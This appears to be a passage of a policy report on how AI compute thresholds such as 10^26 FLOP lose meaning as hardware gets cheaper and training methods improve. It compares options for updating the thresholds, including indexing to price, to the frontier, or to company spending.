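Reaching a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost about as much in 2031 as reaching Europe's threshold of 10^25 does now, and about as much in 2036 as reaching 10^24 does now. By late 2026, an estimated 15 to 50 developers had passed 10^25, and 50 to 100 had passed 10^24. If as many developers were willing to spend the same amounts later, the number above 10^26 would grow from between 5 and 11 to several dozen over the decade, even if the law didn't change. It would grow faster if AI budgets also rose.

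A fixed hardware threshold also becomes cheaper to reach over time. Sixteen H100-equivalents in a finished cluster cost about $830,000 at 2025 prices. On the 49 per cent trend, they would cost about $110,000 after five years and $15,000 after ten. Matching the speed of sixteen H100s now takes 76 RTX 5090 gaming cards. If the speed of gaming cards grew at the same rate, it would take ten cards after five years and two cards after ten years. A limit that now applies to small companies would then apply to some people's desktop computers.

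Models trained below a fixed threshold become more capable as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer who stops just short of 10^26 FLOP in 2031 would get a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP to train today, nearly fifty times the computation used for Grok 4. A developer with $1 million in 2031 could pay for about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the result would match a 2026 run of nearly 2 × 10^27 FLOP. If efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year instead, it would match a run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At either rate, the developer with $1 million would stay below both the Californian and European thresholds while training a model that would take far more computation than either threshold to train today.

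*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments must lower a threshold meant to stop catastrophically dangerous models. It adds that compute rules would probably become unworkable once a single consumer card could train such a model. How soon that might happen depends almost entirely on how fast training methods improve. An RTX 5090 running for two weeks gives 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of 10^26. Leaving aside faster cards, methods that improve 60-fold a year would close that gap in under three and a half years. At threefold a year it would take about twelve and a half years, and at 2.1-fold more than eighteen.

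A strict limit on computation might itself slow this down. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers who can't train at large scale can't use methods that help only at that scale, and would struggle to discover them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some influential methods did nothing for a small model, or made it slightly worse. But researchers limited to small training runs would look for methods that work well at that size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expects this response to a long-term shortage of computing and notes that academic laboratories already do it to some extent.

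### Why the largest developers still gain

Cheaper computing doesn't by itself let small developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. Hardware converts dollars into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance:

performance = algorithms(hardware(dollars))

When a dollar buys more computation, or a given amount of computation yields more performance, a given level of performance costs less and more people can afford it. This is called the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which is called the performance effect, and developers with the largest budgets benefit from it too. If the price of a FLOP halves, a developer with $1 million and one with $1 billion can each afford twice as much computation as before, but the second can still afford a thousand times as much as the first.

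In practice the leaders also raise their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If the developer with $1 billion tripled its budget each year while the other stood still, the ratio would be nine thousand after two years. Leaders also keep some of their methods secret, which *Secret Sauce* takes as a sign that know-how spreads more slowly than people often assume.

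New dangerous abilities should therefore appear first at the companies that spend most, and reach others later. Pilz and colleagues argue that this justifies regulating large users of computing, at least for a time. The delay gives governments a chance to study a new ability and prepare for its spread, but publishing a model's weights removes the delay. In the worked example, the price of matching a $95 million model takes about three years to fall to $1 million.

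The leaders' advantage matters less where an ability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth little. Helping someone make a weapon may be a similar ability, because a model that is good enough to do it remains dangerous even when better models exist. Better models can help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works as well in biology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

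### Hooker's objection and computing after training

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds in their current form would probably fail to reduce risk. Her evidence included small recent models that outperformed much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, beat the older Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

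Defenders of thresholds mostly accept the evidence but dispute its implications. Erben and colleagues agree that a fixed amount of computation cannot track a fixed capability for long, so they would use it only to identify the most advanced models at a given time. They also note that developers have tended to use savings from better methods to train larger models rather than to spend less. In Europe, the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold also helps, but a ban that relies on the threshold alone lacks this safeguard.

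Computation spent after training is harder for a compute-based rule to handle. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and the same model usually does better when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a count of training FLOP leaves out this computation. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and its training almost certainly used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

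On some tests, moving to reasoning models improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The user pays for part of that gain with every answer, so someone with little money can afford one excellent answer but not millions. A hardware threshold at least covers the chips that produce the answers.

Deciding which computation to count is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count failed runs that the developer restarts. They also imagine a regulated model that discovers a much better design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A rule could cover the new model because of where its design came from, but applying it would require deciding how much the regulated model contributed to the discovery.

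### Five ways to change the line

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and wants to know what it should be in 2031. Under the worked example's assumptions, the policies below lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

| Policy | Threshold in 2031 | Cost of reaching it in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 10^26 FLOP | $13 million |
| Raise it as computing gets cheaper, or set it at $95 million | 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP | $95 million |
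| Lower it as methods improve | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $53,000 |
| A tenth of the largest run, if that run doubles in size every year | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | $210 million |

Raising the compute threshold spares small developers and keeps the number of covered models low enough for a regulator to examine. Erben and colleagues add that a capability may become less dangerous as society adapts to it, another reason to raise the threshold. The main weakness of this approach is that models below the threshold become more capable both because methods improve and because the threshold rises.

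Lowering the compute threshold keeps the same capabilities covered as training methods improve, but nobody knows how fast to lower it. If methods become twice as efficient each year, the 2031 threshold should be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it should be 10^21 FLOP, about as much compute as a university group can use in a few days on eight H100s. A regulator that guessed wrong could miss the models it cared about or have to examine thousands of harmless ones.

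Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known run, and reviewing it twice a year. If Grok 4 is taken as the largest run, the threshold today would be about 5 × 10^25. The rule would rely on companies to disclose their largest runs, and few do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) could say only that the largest had "likely" exceeded 10^26. One company's enormous run would also raise the threshold and exempt everyone else's models, however dangerous they were. To reduce that problem, Erben and colleagues suggest following the trend across many large runs instead of a single record.

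A threshold set in dollars adjusts to the price of computing without any review. California legislators added the $100 million test to SB 1047 after critics complained that falling costs would bring ever smaller developers under the bill. But the amount of computation a dollar buys varies widely with the chip, the contract and the month. The price of 10^26 FLOP on rented B200s rose by about 80 per cent during 2026. A law can specify an average market price, as SB 1047 did, but someone then has to calculate that average even though most large contracts are private.

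Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models, using a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing. They expect this to cover five to ten American firms. The rules would apply to o1-mini along with everything else OpenAI makes. They could also cover a company's conduct, such as how it protects its secret methods or watches for sabotage by its own staff. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way.

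The main gap in a spending test is that it misses companies that achieve a lot on a small budget. A trigger of $1 billion a year in research computing would have covered OpenAI in 2024, when it spent $5 billion, but not Z.ai, which spent $216 million in a year and still passed 10^25 FLOP. As methods improve, more companies will be able to do the same for less money. A legislature could catch them by keeping a compute threshold alongside the spending test, but it would have to decide how to update that threshold too.
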